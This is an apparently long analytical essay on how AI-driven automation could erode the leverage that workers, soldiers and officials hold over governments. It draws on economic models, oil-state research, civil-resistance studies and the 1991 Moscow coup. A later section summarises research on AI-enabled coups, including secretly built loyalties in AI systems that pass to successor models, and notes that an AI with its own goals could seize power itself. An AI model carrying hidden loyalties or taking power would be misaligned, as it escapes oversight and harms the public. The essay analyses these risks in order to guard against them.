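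Governments have also withdrawn rights from people whose work they needed, as France did in 1850. So if a democracy collapsed after automation, that alone would not prove that automation caused the collapse.

### How oil states differ from an automated economy

Oil states have always needed workers. In the autumn of 1978, Iranian oil workers went on strike and cut off much of the Shah's income, a great deal of which he had been spending on his armed forces. He left the country in January 1979. Few people produce oil, but they have unusual power to disrupt the state when their industry funds all of it. Ross found that oil exporters had larger military budgets than other countries but no larger share of their workforce under arms, so they still needed soldiers despite the extra money. A state whose machines could extract oil, make repairs and fight would be less exposed to disruption by workers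 and soldiers than any oil state has been.

Most workers in the oil states of Qatar, Kuwait and the United Arab Emirates are foreigners, who cannot vote there and may have to leave when their jobs end. These states need their citizens' labour less but give them far more. This counts against the idea that people gain rights in proportion to their usefulness. Citizenship, family ties and the ability to cause trouble for the government seem to matter more.

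Another difference is that oil states sell to economies that need people. Their income depends on foreign drivers, factories and airlines, and their rulers buy medicines, weapons and machines that foreign workers make. A dictator can do without a productive population of his own partly because other countries have one. If every major economy ran on machines, no outside economy would need people in the same way, so Kuwait's prosperity is not evidence that governments would look after their people in such a world.

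Foreign governments can press oil states to treat people better, but they can also protect a useful dictator from his opponents. An oil state's behaviour therefore partly reflects foreign interests, and is a poor guide to what its rulers would do if they had only their own population to consider. Many of the governments that press for better treatment answer to their own voters. If automation weakened voters in the most powerful democracies, those countries might also have less reason to defend voters elsewhere.

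Income from oil may be less secure than income from AI. Oil prices fall and fields run dry, so a prudent ruler has a reason to keep his people productive in case he needs to tax them again. AI systems that keep improving would give a government no comparable reason. But oil revenue usually goes straight to the state, whereas in many countries income from AI would go first to private companies. The government would have to tax those companies, which might have enough influence to resist.

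Many of the countries likely to automate first already have strong parties and independent courts, which is the most hopeful difference between them and the oil states that dominate this research. Most of those oil states were dictatorships or monarchies before they had oil money, and few had such institutions. Countries that have them start out closer to Norway than to Saudi Arabia, provided the institutions are still there when the countries stop needing workers.

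## What automation does to workers' leverage

A country may still need its workers long after machines have taken over most of their tasks. Workers' leverage depends more on whether machines can produce anything without them than on how many tasks people still do.

### The last essential task

Suppose each unit of a product requires ten tasks, and a worker or a machine can do one task for one unit in a day. The economy has 100 workers, who can each do any of the ten tasks, and a number of machines, which can do only some of them. Competition among employers sets a worker's pay equal to the output that one more worker would add.

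| Tasks machines can do | Machines | Output | Output if all workers leave | Pay per worker |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 | 10 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 3 | 60 | 14.3 | 0 | 0.14 |
| 4 | 60 | 16 | 0 | 0.10 |
| 9 | 1,000 | 100 | 0 | 1.00 |
| 10 | 1,000 | 110 | 100 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 1,900 | 200 | 190 | 0.10 |

While even one task still needs a person, a walkout stops all production. Suppose production takes ten tasks, machines can do nine of them, and output is 100 units. If machines become able to do the tenth task too, output rises by a tenth, but a walkout now cuts it by 10 units instead of 100, and pay falls by nine-tenths. Once the owners have 1,900 machines, a walkout cuts output by only 5%, because the machines can produce the rest alone.

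The example assumes that nobody can make up for a missing task by doing more of another. The economist Michael Kremer built a similar model in 1993 and named it after the O-ring, the rubber seal whose failure destroyed the space shuttle Challenger. *Artificial Intelligence and work* (2022), a review of social science research, quotes the economist David Autor's conclusion that when machines make some steps cheaper or more reliable, the remaining human steps become more valuable. *O-Ring Automation* (Gans and Goldfarb, 2026) also finds that workers' income can rise under partial automation. It adds that firms may have to automate several tasks at once even when the technology improves smoothly. Workers might therefore notice little for years and then lose a group of tasks together.

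Amodei accepts that this is how farming developed. When machines did 90% of a job, people could do ten times as much of the other 10%. He doubts that weaknesses in AI will last long enough to preserve such a role for people, because developers test each model for them and train the next one to overcome them. For example, early image generators drew hands with the wrong number of fingers, and many people wrongly thought this limit was permanent.

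### Why wages are a poor warning

Pay in the table falls from 0.14 to 0.10 once machines can do a fourth task, although a walkout would still stop all production. Some workers now compete with machines, which lowers everyone's pay because the workers are interchangeable. Pay recovers only when there are enough machines to make people scarce again.

Korinek and Suh (2024), in *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, derive this pattern from a fuller model. In one simulation, a burst of automation makes wages collapse, and they rise again once investment in machines has caught up. In two others, machines can do every task after five years and twenty years respectively, and wages collapse as that point approaches. Workers in the first simulation would for a time be badly paid but still indispensable, so they would have both a strong reason to strike and the collective power to do it.

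Restrepo (2025), in *We Won’t be Missed*, expects average wages to be higher after AGI than before it, even as labour's share of national income falls towards zero. He distinguishes bottleneck work, which has to expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, which does not. Energy production is probably bottleneck work, while hospitality is probably supplementary. He assumes that computing power keeps growing and that AI can eventually do any job with enough computing power. On those assumptions, machines end up doing every kind of bottleneck work, though people may do some of it alongside them.

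In the simplest version of his model, output then becomes

*Y* = *A*(*Q* + *H*),

where *Q* is the economy's computing power, *H* is the computing power it would take to replace all human work, and *A* is what a unit of computing power produces. Workers together earn *AH*, because that is what they save their employers. If they all walked out, the economy would also lose *AH*. Labour's share of income, *H*/(*Q* + *H*), is therefore also the share of output that a walkout would cost.

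American workers receive roughly 60% of national income, but an economy with no workers at all would produce close to nothing. Labour's share of income therefore understates how much output workers could withhold today, and it would become an accurate guide only after they had lost most of their leverage.

Restrepo's figures suggest how far this could go. By the higher estimates he cites, a human brain performs about 10¹⁸ operations a second, so 8 billion people perform about 8 × 10²⁷. The world's computers perform about 10²¹, as many as a thousand brains. He also cites an estimate that computing power could reach 10⁵⁴ operations a second in the very long run. People would then account for less than one part in 10²⁶ of it. No one knows how much of that growth will happen, or when.

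*Resolving the automation paradox* (2026) reports that labour's share of income in the United States fell from 67.8% to 58.4% between 1987 and 2019, and estimates that further automation would lower it again but raise average wages. However, *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* (2026) shows that pay in the remaining human jobs can hold steady or rise while workers' total income collapses. For example, if 1,000 jobs paying 50 became 10 jobs paying 80, average pay would rise by 60% and total pay would fall by 98%. The 990 people who lost their jobs would have no leverage, though the remaining ten might have enormous leverage if their work was essential.

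### What has happened so far

Automation can weaken workers' bargaining power before any machines are installed. The economists Sylvain Leduc and Zheng Liu argue in *Automation, Bargaining Power, and Labor Market Fluctuations* (2024) that the threat of automation holds wages down, because an employer who could buy a robot can more easily refuse a pay rise. The threat is strongest in booms, when scarce workers would otherwise gain the most. Leduc and Liu infer this from a model fitted to American data, not from observing pay negotiations.

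Successful bargaining can also make a job more likely to be automated. Acemoglu and Restrepo (2025), in *Automation and Rent Dissipation*, show that firms tend to automate jobs that pay more than the workers could earn elsewhere. Suppose two workers could each earn 20 in another job. One is paid 20, and the other, who has a union, is paid 30. If a machine that can do either job costs 25, the firm will replace only the union member. If this is common, automation may first remove the workers who have been best at turning leverage into pay.

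Some workers have used their leverage to limit AI. *Artificial Intelligence as an Economic, Environmental, Geopolitical, and Social Transformation* (2026) describes how Hollywood writers made AI a central issue of their 2023 strike and won protection for their authorship and their work, although the agreement did not settle whether studios may train AI on their scripts. Actors won different safeguards in a strike the same year, and some American journalists have won enforceable limits on how their employers use AI. But agreements like these cover only a minority of workers, and the studios agreed to theirs when they could not make films without writers and actors.

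In the wider labour market, the clearest change affects people starting their careers. Erik Brynjolfsson, Bharat Chandar and Ruyu Chen of Stanford reported in August 2026 that AI had caused no widespread displacement, but that employment of 22- to 25-year-olds in the jobs most exposed to AI was 19% below that of their peers. *Agentic Inequality* (2025) described a similar pattern in earlier research, in which employment was stable across the economy but exposed industries hired fewer junior workers.

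AI may not be the reason firms are hiring fewer beginners. Many of the jobs exposed to AI are desk jobs that people can do from home, and an employer who finds it hard to train beginners remotely may hire fewer of them regardless of what AI can do. Even if AI is the cause, senior staff may have gained leverage for now, since firms are training fewer people who could replace them.

The share of US firms using AI rose from 18% to 22% in eight months, according to the Census Bureau's business survey. But that figure counts a shop that writes its advertisements with a chatbot the same as a company that has automated its accounts department. Imas explains in *How Will AI-driven Automation Actually Affect Jobs?* why even complete automation of a task can lead to more hiring. If AI doubles what each worker produces and the price falls, the industry needs 50% more workers if customers buy three times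 as much, but 40% fewer if they buy only 20% more. The outcome also depends on how many other tasks the job includes.

None of these figures measures political leverage directly. To do that, researchers would need to know how much a government or its wealthy supporters would lose if a group stopped work, and how soon machines could replace the lost work. Strikes give some idea of both, but few countries have had a general strike since AI came into wide use.

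### The people who build the machines

Engineers and researchers at AI companies probably have more leverage per person than almost any other workers, since few people can do their jobs and competitors want to hire them. In November 2023, OpenAI's board dismissed its chief executive, Sam Altman. More than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to leave for Microsoft, and Altman was back within days. The threat worked because OpenAI needed these employees and Microsoft had offered to hire them.

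In July 2026, staff at AI developers wrote a letter about the speed of the technology itself, called *Pacing the Frontier*. A letter puts pressure on a company only if the people behind it might stop working or leave. These staff also have a harder task than the employees who wanted Altman back, because an engineer who leaves for a competitor helps that competitor go faster, and if the staff of one company slow down, the others pull ahead. To slow the whole industry, staff at several companies would have to act together, against the interests of firms in which many of them own shares.

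Even when staff win, a company can later go back on its promises. In 2018 several thousand Google employees protested against a contract to help the US military analyse drone footage. Google let the contract lapse and promised not to develop AI for weapons, but it dropped that promise in 2025.

Anthropic has published figures that bear on how long such staff will remain essential. It estimates that its AI model, Claude, "led" under 1% of the company's AI research and development in February 2026 and 26% in August, under human supervision. Anthropic used its own models to make the ratings, and an AI company may benefit from seeming to progress quickly. The share of work Claude leads is also weak evidence of how much a walkout would disrupt the company. If the work that people lead is essential to the rest, the company would still stop without them when Claude leads 26% of the work, and perhaps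 when it leads 90%.

If these employees expect to become dispensable, they have the same reason as the poor in Acemoglu and Robinson's model to demand something lasting while they can. They could ask for more than a promise, such as outside inspectors or legal protection for whistleblowers. But they are well paid and few in number, and they might not use their leverage on behalf of anyone else.

### Trading with machines that are better at everything

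Some economists expect people to keep useful work even if AI is better at every task, because of comparative advantage, a principle that David Ricardo set out in 1817. Suppose an AI system can translate 1,000 pages or check 500 accounts in an hour, while a person can translate one page or check one account. The AI system gives up two pages for every account it checks, whereas the person gives up one. If the person checks accounts and receives a page and a half of translation for each, both sides gain half a page per account.

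Amodei replies that even tiny transaction costs could make such trades pointless if AI is thousands of times more productive. In the example, half a page is worth 1.8 seconds of the AI system's time. If explaining the job to the person and checking the result takes longer than that, the system's owner does better without him. But AI might reduce the cost of arranging trades, so people could still find work, though perhaps at very low wages.

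Restrepo raises a different objection, that any bottleneck tasks people kept to themselves would hold back everything else as computing power grew, so AI would have to do them too.

Both replies concern jobs and pay rather than leverage. Comparative advantage guarantees only that each side gains something from the trade. For each account the person refused to check, the owner would lose 1.8 seconds. People could keep their jobs under these conditions but have almost nothing to bargain with.

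### Work that people want from people

A more promising source of jobs is work in which customers are paying partly for a person. Borretti's *When The Future Doesn't Need Us* quotes Imas, who predicts that as machines make goods cheaper, spending will move to what he calls the relational sector. His examples include nurses, teachers, therapists, personal chefs and live performers.

Borretti thinks people in such an economy would be powerless even with full employment. He argues that nothing would happen if every boutique fitness instructor went on strike. People after AI would be in the opposite position to medieval peasants, he thinks, because they could talk to each other constantly but would have nothing vital to withhold.

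The economist Restrepo argues that some supplementary work stays with people because they do it so cheaply that computing power is worth more elsewhere. According to Fortune's (2026) summary of his view, most of what people do for a living is not important enough to replace. Workers whose jobs survive for this reason have an income but very little leverage.

Borretti's argument is weaker for some of these jobs than for others. A strike by childcare workers can keep thousands of parents home from work, which matters a great deal to employers as long as they need those parents. Workers can also have leverage by providing anything else the powerful value. A billionaire whose machines supply all his goods may still want a human doctor, an audience and somebody to teach his children. But he could probably find a few people willing to do this, and the rest of the population would gain nothing from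 his need for them.

Borretti raises a problem with his own theory, which is that rich countries have moved steadily into services without becoming more authoritarian. He answers that office workers benefit from the leverage of other workers. In France, for example, the roughly 20% of the economy outside services can still bring the country to a standstill. He dislikes this answer because it is hard to disprove. If he is right, democracies might look healthy until machines replace the last dockers and lorry drivers. He also thinks it possible that institutions will carry on, since everyone with power may prefer stability.

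Governments could reserve some essential jobs for people by law. Korinek and Suh call these "nostalgic jobs" and mention priests and judges. If there were enough of them, wages could keep growing even if machines could do everything. These jobs might also preserve workers' leverage, because a strike by judges would close the courts. But that leverage would last only while the law kept machines out of the courtroom, and a government facing such a strike would have a strong reason to change the law.

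### People as customers and as sources of information

If citizens lived on money taxed from the owners of the machines, they would have leverage as customers only while the owners could not abolish the tax. This weakens another common reply, that companies will always need somebody to buy what they make. Suppose a government taxes the owners 100 and gives the money to citizens, who spend it on the owners' goods, which cost 60 to make. A boycott would cost the owners 40 as long as the tax continued. But with no tax and no customers, the owners would be 60 better off than if they paid the tax and sold the goods.

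An individual company would still want citizens' money, because it receives all the revenue from each sale but pays only part of the tax. Competition therefore gives companies a reason to please customers who have money, but no reason to make sure that people have it. *Position*, the paper on token taxes, describes a possible later stage in which AI systems consume resources as well as produce them. Companies might then be able to sell to AI systems instead of people.

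People also supply the writing, research and records that developers use to train AI. In *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration*, Vincent, Prewitt and Li (2025) propose that journalists, researchers and artists form organisations to negotiate how companies may use their work. Information is easy to copy, so an individual seller has almost no bargaining power, but a large group could demand payment or limits on what companies do with the results.

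Vincent and colleagues argue that AI companies would benefit too, because people who share in the gains provide better information. This gives the companies some reason to bargain even if no law compels them. But creators cannot withhold what developers have already copied, and their position would weaken if AI learned mainly from experiments or from text that other AI systems produced. Creators would also need help from the state, so Vincent and colleagues ask governments to confirm that organisations bargaining for creators do not break competition law. They also want information producers to close off the ways companies could take the material without negotiating.

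### Shares in the machines

If income comes from machines, ordinary people could own some of them, but at present most own very little. Trammell and Patel (2025) report in *Capital in the 22nd Century* that about a quarter of Americans have no wealth or are in debt, and that 42% owned no stocks in 2022. Among the poorer half, about half of wealth is in property, usually a family home, which contributes nothing to an automated economy. Private companies, in which small investors can rarely buy shares, hold 19% of American corporate capital, up from 8% in 2000.

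People would also have to become owners before total labour income collapses, because after that, as *Automation, Savings, and Breakaway to a Post-Labour Economy* points out, workers can no longer buy capital out of their wages. Even if everyone started with equal capital, the equality might not last, because richer investors tend to save more and earn higher returns. If two families started with the same capital, and one's grew by 20% a year and the other's by 15%, the first would be more than eight times as rich after 50 years.

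Trammell and Patel therefore recommend a steeply progressive tax on capital, heavy taxes on large inheritances and subsidies for small ones. They expect owners to respond by investing abroad. At a 5% annual return on capital, an investor who redirects new investment would take around a decade to have twice as much capital in a low-tax country as in a high-tax one. At a 100% return, it would take a year. Factories that do not need local workers can also be built almost anywhere. The need for workers has helped governments tax capital by tying it to the places where workers live.

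Shareholders depend on courts to make companies pay them, and governments depend on officials to collect taxes on capital. If most people are no longer useful as workers, those who control the state and the machines may see little reason to enforce shareholders' claims or collect those taxes. Trammell and Patel reply that redistribution should become easier as long as democracy lasts, because governments would no longer need to let people keep high earnings to encourage hard work, and voters tend to think inherited wealth is less deserved than wages.

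They also believe that democracy could survive without workers' leverage, because power can come from being able to destroy things as well as from being needed to produce them. They compare this to exercise, which people once got from physical work and could get at the gym when that work disappeared. Society might likewise design a system that gave many people enough power to demand a say, but not enough to devastate the world. They do not explain in detail how it would work. It would be hard to give many people the means to do serious harm without including some reckless ones, and an elite would have good reason to develop defences against those means.

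Rivalry may offer small shareholders better protection. Large owners need property law to protect them from one another, and a court that let one company cheat its small investors might set a precedent that worried large owners too. But elites have often written laws that protected only themselves, as the Polish nobles did. Trammell and Patel do not claim an obvious solution to the inequality they predict.

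### Public funds and dividends

A government could own shares on everyone's behalf and pay each citizen a dividend. Alaska has done something like this with its oil money since 1982. The state constitution protects the fund's capital but not the dividend. In 2016, after oil prices had fallen, Governor Bill Walker vetoed about half of the money for that year's payments, and the state's supreme court upheld the veto. Even in a democracy whose residents could vote the governor out, constitutional protection for the fund was not enough to protect the income from it.

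Defenders of such funds can point out that Alaska still pays the dividend after more than four decades. Everyone receives it, and politicians have competed over how large it should be. *How to Count AIs* (2026) replies more generally that people will keep the power to vote, elect representatives and regulate AI, and can use it to redistribute income to those who lose their jobs. This is a good answer if voting rights last after workers lose their leverage, but if they don't, voters could lose both the dividend and the power to defend it.

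Money might also fail to replace what people value in their work. Jacobs (2026), in *What is Work For?*, surveyed 8,234 working-age adults in Britain, the United States, Denmark and India. Only 26% of workers valued their jobs mainly for pay and benefits. Most would leave for a guaranteed income equal to their salary, but a fifth would stay even if offered 120% of it. Those who expected AI to harm jobs in their industry were more inclined to believe that the political system is rigged, and this difference was larger among people who valued work for its purpose, companionship or status.

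Jacobs's survey cannot show that AI caused these attitudes, but it suggests that a dividend would not necessarily prevent political unrest. A government that feared unrest might have to offer people more than money. But angry people who no longer meet at work may find it harder to organise, and a government confident in its police might offer nothing.

### Taxes on the use of AI

Taxes on wages would raise little in an automated economy. *Position* cites a formula by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood for the most that a government can collect from labour, as a share of GDP:

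maximum revenue = (1 − *α*) / (1 + *ε*(1 − *α*)).

Here *α* is the share of income that goes to capital, and *ε* reflects how strongly taxable labour income responds to taxation. If *ε* is 0.5, the maximum is 46% of GDP when capital receives 40% of income, less than 10% when it receives 90%, and about 1% when it receives 99%.

A token tax would replace some of this revenue. Tokens are the small pieces of text by which companies measure and bill AI use. A 10% tax would raise 10 cents for every dollar a customer spends on them. The cloud companies that run the models would count the tokens and report them. If they could not verify the number from outside, they would apply a rate based on average use, and if that failed too, auditors would examine the model from the inside. The tax would go to the country where people use the AI, so countries without their own AI companies would also receive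 some revenue.

Cloud companies might be reluctant to enforce the tax, since AI developers are among their most important customers and some cloud companies develop AI themselves. *Position* acknowledges that the countries with the most powerful AI industries might block the tax. To address citizens' loss of leverage, it proposes passing the law early, before governments lose their incentive to look after people. Starting early would help if the tax created agencies and beneficiaries that could defend it, but a later government could still repeal it.

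Governments have a direct interest in enforcing a tax, unlike a dividend, because they want revenue whether or not they need their citizens. They may well collect a token tax long after most people have stopped working, but they would have less reason to spend the money on those people. A court could order a government to make the payments, but it would need officials, and perhaps eventually police, willing to carry out the order.

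## What automation does to the need for soldiers, police and officials

A ruler whose wealth comes from oil wells or robot-run factories still needs police and officials to guard the palace, make arrests and keep records. He can lose power if they stop obeying, so they can have enormous leverage even though they produce no goods.

Soldiers' leverage over a ruler may do little for anyone else. Suppose a ruler has an income of 100 and needs 1,000 soldiers to keep it. He could share 50 among the soldiers and leave the rest of the population with nothing. Other people benefit only if soldiers object to harming them, perhaps because they come from the same towns. Rulers can avoid such objections by recruiting outsiders. Bahrain's ruling family, which is Sunni in a mostly Shia country, staffed its police and army largely with Sunnis, many of them foreigners. These forces stayed loyal during the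 2011 uprising.

### Obedience that people can withdraw

The American political scientist Gene Sharp built a theory of nonviolent resistance on this kind of dependence. In *The Politics of Nonviolent Action, Part 1*, Sharp (1973) argued that power comes from sources in society that people can cut off by refusing to cooperate. He rejected the common view that power comes from violence and that only greater violence can control it.

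Sharp (1990), in *The Role of Power in Nonviolent Struggle*, lists six sources of a ruler's power: authority, the number of people who help the ruler, their skills and knowledge, habits and beliefs that favour obedience, material resources, and the ability to punish. When people stop accepting a ruler's authority, they begin to withhold help, and the ruler has to rely more on punishment. But punishment requires police and soldiers willing to carry it out, and it works only if its victims give in. Sharp adds that a ruler who wants more detailed control over people needs more helpers.

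In March 1920, officials in Berlin helped defeat a coup by refusing to cooperate with it. Wolfgang Kapp, a nationalist civil servant, had taken the capital with a brigade of irregular troops, and the elected government had fled. Senior officials ignored his instructions, the central bank refused to give him money, and a general strike shut down the city. Kapp gave up after four days. An automated payment system might have released the money to him if he had obtained the right password.

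Sharp thought that discontented people also need unions, churches, parties or villages through which to resist together, because otherwise a united minority can deal with them one at a time. Martin (1989), in *Gene Sharp's Theory of Power*, objected that the theory still oversimplifies society by dividing it into rulers and subjects. Nearly everyone in a bureaucracy has both a boss and subordinates, and many people who suffer under a system also gain something from it. Martin nevertheless considered the theory more useful to activists than the alternatives academics preferred.

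One of Martin's criticisms, that people's ability to withdraw support depends partly on technology, matters especially for automation. A community that can feed and house itself is better able to resist, and telephones help resisters more than television does. AI could change several of Sharp's sources of power, because it could supply a ruler with helpers, skills and the means to punish. It could also overturn Sharp's rule that closer control requires more people. In 1989 the East German secret police, the Stasi, had about 91,000 full-time staff and a large network of informers to watch some 16 million people. A government with software that could read everyone's messages would need far fewer people to do the same work.

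### How often resistance succeeds

The best-known test of these ideas is *Why Civil Resistance Works* (2011) by the political scientists Erica Chenoweth and Maria Stephan. They studied 323 campaigns between 1900 and 2006 that aimed to remove a government, end an occupation or win independence for a territory. About 53% of the mainly nonviolent campaigns succeeded, compared with 26% of the violent ones.

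Chenoweth and Stephan attribute much of the difference to the number of participants. More people can join a march or a boycott than a guerrilla army, and a large, varied crowd is more likely to include people soldiers know. Security forces defected more in larger campaigns, and campaigns with defections were much more likely to succeed. Chenoweth often tells the story of a Serbian policeman who ignored an order to shoot at protesters in 2000 because he thought his children were among them.

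The figures do not prove that defections caused the victories. Soldiers, like workers who join a protest movement, may turn against a government because they see that it is already weak. The political scientist Alexei Anisin argued in *Debunking the Myths Behind Nonviolent Civil Resistance* (2020) that the data left out relevant campaigns, and that many campaigns counted as nonviolent involved riots or other unarmed violence. If he is right, the comparison between violent and nonviolent campaigns is less reliable, but the argument about obedience is mostly unaffected, since soldiers can also refuse to fire on rioters.

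Nonviolent campaigns have also become less successful. In *The Future of Nonviolent Resistance* (2020), Chenoweth reported that they succeeded about 65% of the time in the 1990s but less than 34% after 2010. Violent campaigns did even worse, at 8%. Governments had learned to respond more cleverly, but Chenoweth attributed much of the decline to changes in the campaigns themselves. The average campaign involved 2.7% of the population at its peak in the 1990s but only 1.3% after 2010, and campaigns came to rely more on street demonstrations and less on strikes. People still staffed every army and police force throughout this period, so the need for human soldiers was already giving protesters less protection than it once had.

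### Moscow, August 1991

The leaders of the attempted coup in Moscow in August 1991 controlled almost every Soviet institution that could use force. They included the defence minister, the interior minister and the head of the security service, the KGB. On 18 August they confined the Soviet president, Mikhail Gorbachev, to his holiday house in Crimea, two days before he was due to sign a treaty that would have given the Soviet republics much more power. The next morning they declared a state of emergency and sent tanks into the capital.

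The plotters failed to arrest Boris Yeltsin, whom voters had elected president of the Russian republic two months earlier. Yeltsin reached the White House, the Russian parliament building, where he climbed onto a tank outside and called for a general strike. State television, which the plotters supposedly controlled, showed him on the tank on the evening news. Tens of thousands of people gathered to defend the building, and a few tank crews joined them.

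The plotters planned an assault for the night of 20 August that required paratroopers, interior ministry troops and the KGB's elite Alpha unit to act together. Officers who inspected the area warned that an attack would kill a great many civilians. Members of Alpha did not want to take part, and commanders of the other forces stalled. The assault never took place, though three young men died that night when protesters confronted armoured vehicles nearby. On 21 August the defence minister ordered the troops out of the city, and Gorbachev was back in Moscow within hours.

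Both checks helped defeat the coup. Yeltsin was a rival with an elected office, so officers who rejected the plotters had another authority to obey. But he had few troops of his own and probably could not have held the White House against a determined attack. The officers' unwillingness to attack saved him, so on the decisive night the plotters' dependence on them mattered more than Yeltsin's rival authority.

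Their motives were probably mixed. Naunihal Singh, who studies coups, argues in *Seizing Power* (2014) that officers mainly want to avoid fighting one another, so they try to join whichever side they expect to win. On this view, the television report mattered because it made the plotters look as if they were losing control. An officer who refuses for this reason may not support democracy, and he might obey the same order from a leader who looked stronger. In October 1993 Yeltsin ordered the army to attack the White House, which his opponents in parliament were occupying. The generals hesitated, but their tanks shelled the building.

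### How AI could make a coup easier

Suppose a coup needs the cooperation of 20 commanders, each of whom has a 90% chance of obeying. If they decide independently, the chance that all of them obey is 12%. With five commanders it rises to 59%, and with one it is 90%. Real commanders watch each other, and a coup can often survive a few refusals, so these figures exaggerate the difference. But a plotter would still have a reason to replace people with machines, even if each person was likely to obey.

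Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar (2025), in *AI-enabled Coups*, describe three ways in which AI could let a small group seize power, two of which depend on the loyalty of AI systems. In one, a head of state or company openly replaces staff with AI systems that are loyal to him personally. A president with a robot army would no longer need to persuade officers that his orders were legal. In the other, someone secretly builds a loyalty into systems that other people believe are neutral. A company executive could do this before selling the systems to the army, and systems that help design their successors could pass the loyalty on.

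The remaining danger is exclusive access to the most capable AI. If a few people at one company controlled systems that were better than anyone else's at hacking, strategy and weapons design, they might not need an existing army. They could also combine these methods. A small number of secretly loyal military systems might be enough for a coup, because some have succeeded with a few battalions while the rest of the army waited to see what would happen.

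Amodei similarly fears that there could be too few "fingers on the button", with one person or a handful operating an army of drones. He points out that the people who carry out a dictator's orders today often have limits to how cruel they will be. Although he runs an AI company, he counts AI companies among the possible threats, and he doubts that ordinary corporate governance, which exists mainly to protect shareholders and prevent fraud, could control them.

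A ruler may not have to replace everyone with machines. If a security force needs 50 technicians instead of 50,000 soldiers, he still depends on the technicians, but he can choose and watch them much more carefully. He can also reward them more, since a $50 million bonus fund would give each soldier $1,000 but each technician $1 million. The technicians may also never meet the people their machines arrest.

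A comment on the LessWrong forum post *AI-enabled coups* argues that a coup leader who relied on AI would have to trust it to seize power for him, and could not easily use people to control it at the same time. If the AI had goals of its own, it could take the power for itself. This risk might make a cautious plotter hesitate, but it might not deter one who overestimated his control over the AI, and neither outcome would return any power to the public.

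### Preventing protest before soldiers have to decide

Soldiers might refuse an order to fire on a crowd, but better surveillance could let the police find organisers before a crowd forms, so that the government never has to give the order.

Beraja, Kao and colleagues (2023) looked for this effect in China in *AI-tocracy*. They matched 9,267 protests, demands and threats between 2014 and 2020 with government purchasing records. The records include a 2018 contract for a police facial-recognition system in Heilongjiang province that had to cover at least 30 million people. When unrest in a prefecture, a district within a province, rose by one standard deviation (a measure of how widely figures typically vary), its police bought about 0.2 standard deviations more facial-recognition AI the next quarter.

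It is harder to tell whether the technology then reduced unrest. The police buy it where they expect trouble, so a simple comparison might make facial recognition look as if it caused protests. Beraja and colleagues therefore used the weather, because when unrest breaks out elsewhere in China, local conditions such as thunder and rain affect whether it also breaks out in a given prefecture. They tested whether weather that made unrest more likely had a smaller effect in prefectures with more facial recognition.

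A one-standard-deviation increase in facial recognition reduced the effect of such weather by about a quarter. The reduction was about half when the police had also bought more high-resolution cameras, but cameras alone did not reduce the effect. AI purchases by other public bodies, such as hospitals and schools, had no clear effect, so the result probably doesn't just reflect better-run local governments.

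The evidence is suggestive but not conclusive. The main estimate is imprecise, and in the simplest version of the analysis it narrowly misses the usual 5% threshold for statistical significance. Although the weather is random, purchases of facial recognition are not, so the police forces that bought it may also have become more repressive in other ways. The researchers tried to allow for this and found, for instance, that past unrest did not produce the same pattern and that accounting for police hiring barely changed the result. They do not claim that China's political stability rests mainly on AI.

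Police departments also hired fewer people in the year after they bought the technology, and more of the new recruits worked at desks instead of on patrol. This is fairly direct evidence that machines can reduce the number of people whose obedience a government needs. But policing was still far from fully automated, since officers had to act on what the software found.

The same economists reported in *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI* (2023) that autocracies and weak democracies were especially likely to buy facial recognition from China, particularly in years of domestic unrest. These studies mostly cover facial recognition. Amodei expects powerful AI to do much more, and thinks it might detect opposition to the government even in people who never openly criticise it. He also warns that American law may not prevent such surveillance. The government could probably record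 conversations in public places without violating the constitution, and AI would make it practical to search all the recordings.

### AI that refuses illegal orders

AI systems that refuse illegal orders could take over the role of soldiers who refuse them. *Law-Following AI* (2025), by the legal scholar Cullen O'Keefe and colleagues, proposes that developers design AI agents to refuse such orders so that they cannot serve as "AI henchmen". Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar want similar limits on helping with coups to apply to heads of companies and governments as well as to ordinary users.

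In some ways a machine might be better than a person at refusing an illegal order, because nobody can threaten its family or offer it a promotion. But machines of the same design will tend to make the same decision. Suppose each of 50 soldiers has a 10% chance of refusing. If they decide independently, there is a 99.5% chance that at least one refuses, and the others may then reconsider. If 50 copies of one AI system all make the same decision, with a 10% chance of refusing, there is a 90% chance that none of them refuses. If they do refuse, the operation stops, whereas a single soldier's refusal often changes nothing.

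Whether an AI system would refuse a ruler's orders depends almost entirely on how the developer trained it and who can change it. A ruler who can retrain the system, or obtain a copy without the restrictions, can get around a refusal. Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar therefore recommend that outside experts inspect AI systems for hidden loyalties, and that developers protect the systems from tampering, including by their own senior staff. Inspectors would need to find loyalties that skilled engineers had tried to hide, which may be very difficult.

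A government can also change the law. In 1850 the French government restricted the vote by passing a law, and a machine that obeyed the law would have helped to enforce it. Developers could tell systems to follow the constitution or international law instead, but somebody would have to decide what those required in a crisis. Armies will probably resist any design that might make a weapon refuse a lawful order in battle.

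### Sharing control

A government could instead require several bodies to approve certain uses of AI. Amodei suggests that branches of government other than the executive might need to oversee autonomous weapons directly. If three bodies decided independently and each had a 20% chance of agreeing to an illegal order, the chance that all three would agree would be less than 1%. The check on power would then come from rivalry between these bodies, much as Madison set the branches of government against one another, rather than from the government's dependence on soldiers, police and officials.

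The bodies have to be independent for this to work. If the president appoints all three and can dismiss them, the chance that all three agree may be close to 20%. Their approval must also be technically necessary, so that no administrator can switch the requirement off. Requiring several approvals also slows decisions, which gives a government at war an excuse to abandon the requirement.

A leader can have sole command and still need other people to obey, as with nuclear weapons in the United States. The president alone has the authority to order a nuclear attack, but crews carry out the order, and a rule requires two people to act together when they do. If machines replaced the crews and nothing else changed, the president could launch an attack without anyone else's agreement.

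Davidson, Finnveden and Hadshar also recommend that governments buy AI from several suppliers, that companies share access to their most powerful systems with more than one outside body, and that developers tell the public what their systems can do. Leaders may be more willing to accept such rules now than later, because few can be sure they would end up in control after a coup, and someone who expects to win has much less reason to agree.

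### Companies that say no

Companies can also refuse to sell AI for certain purposes, and the United States government challenged one such refusal in early 2026. Anthropic had a defence contract worth up to $200 million, but its terms ruled out mass surveillance of Americans and fully autonomous weapons. The Pentagon demanded that the company drop both restrictions and allow any lawful use of its AI, and Anthropic refused. In late February, President Trump ordered federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth moved to label the company a risk to the military's supply chain, a measure normally used against firms with links to foreign adversaries.

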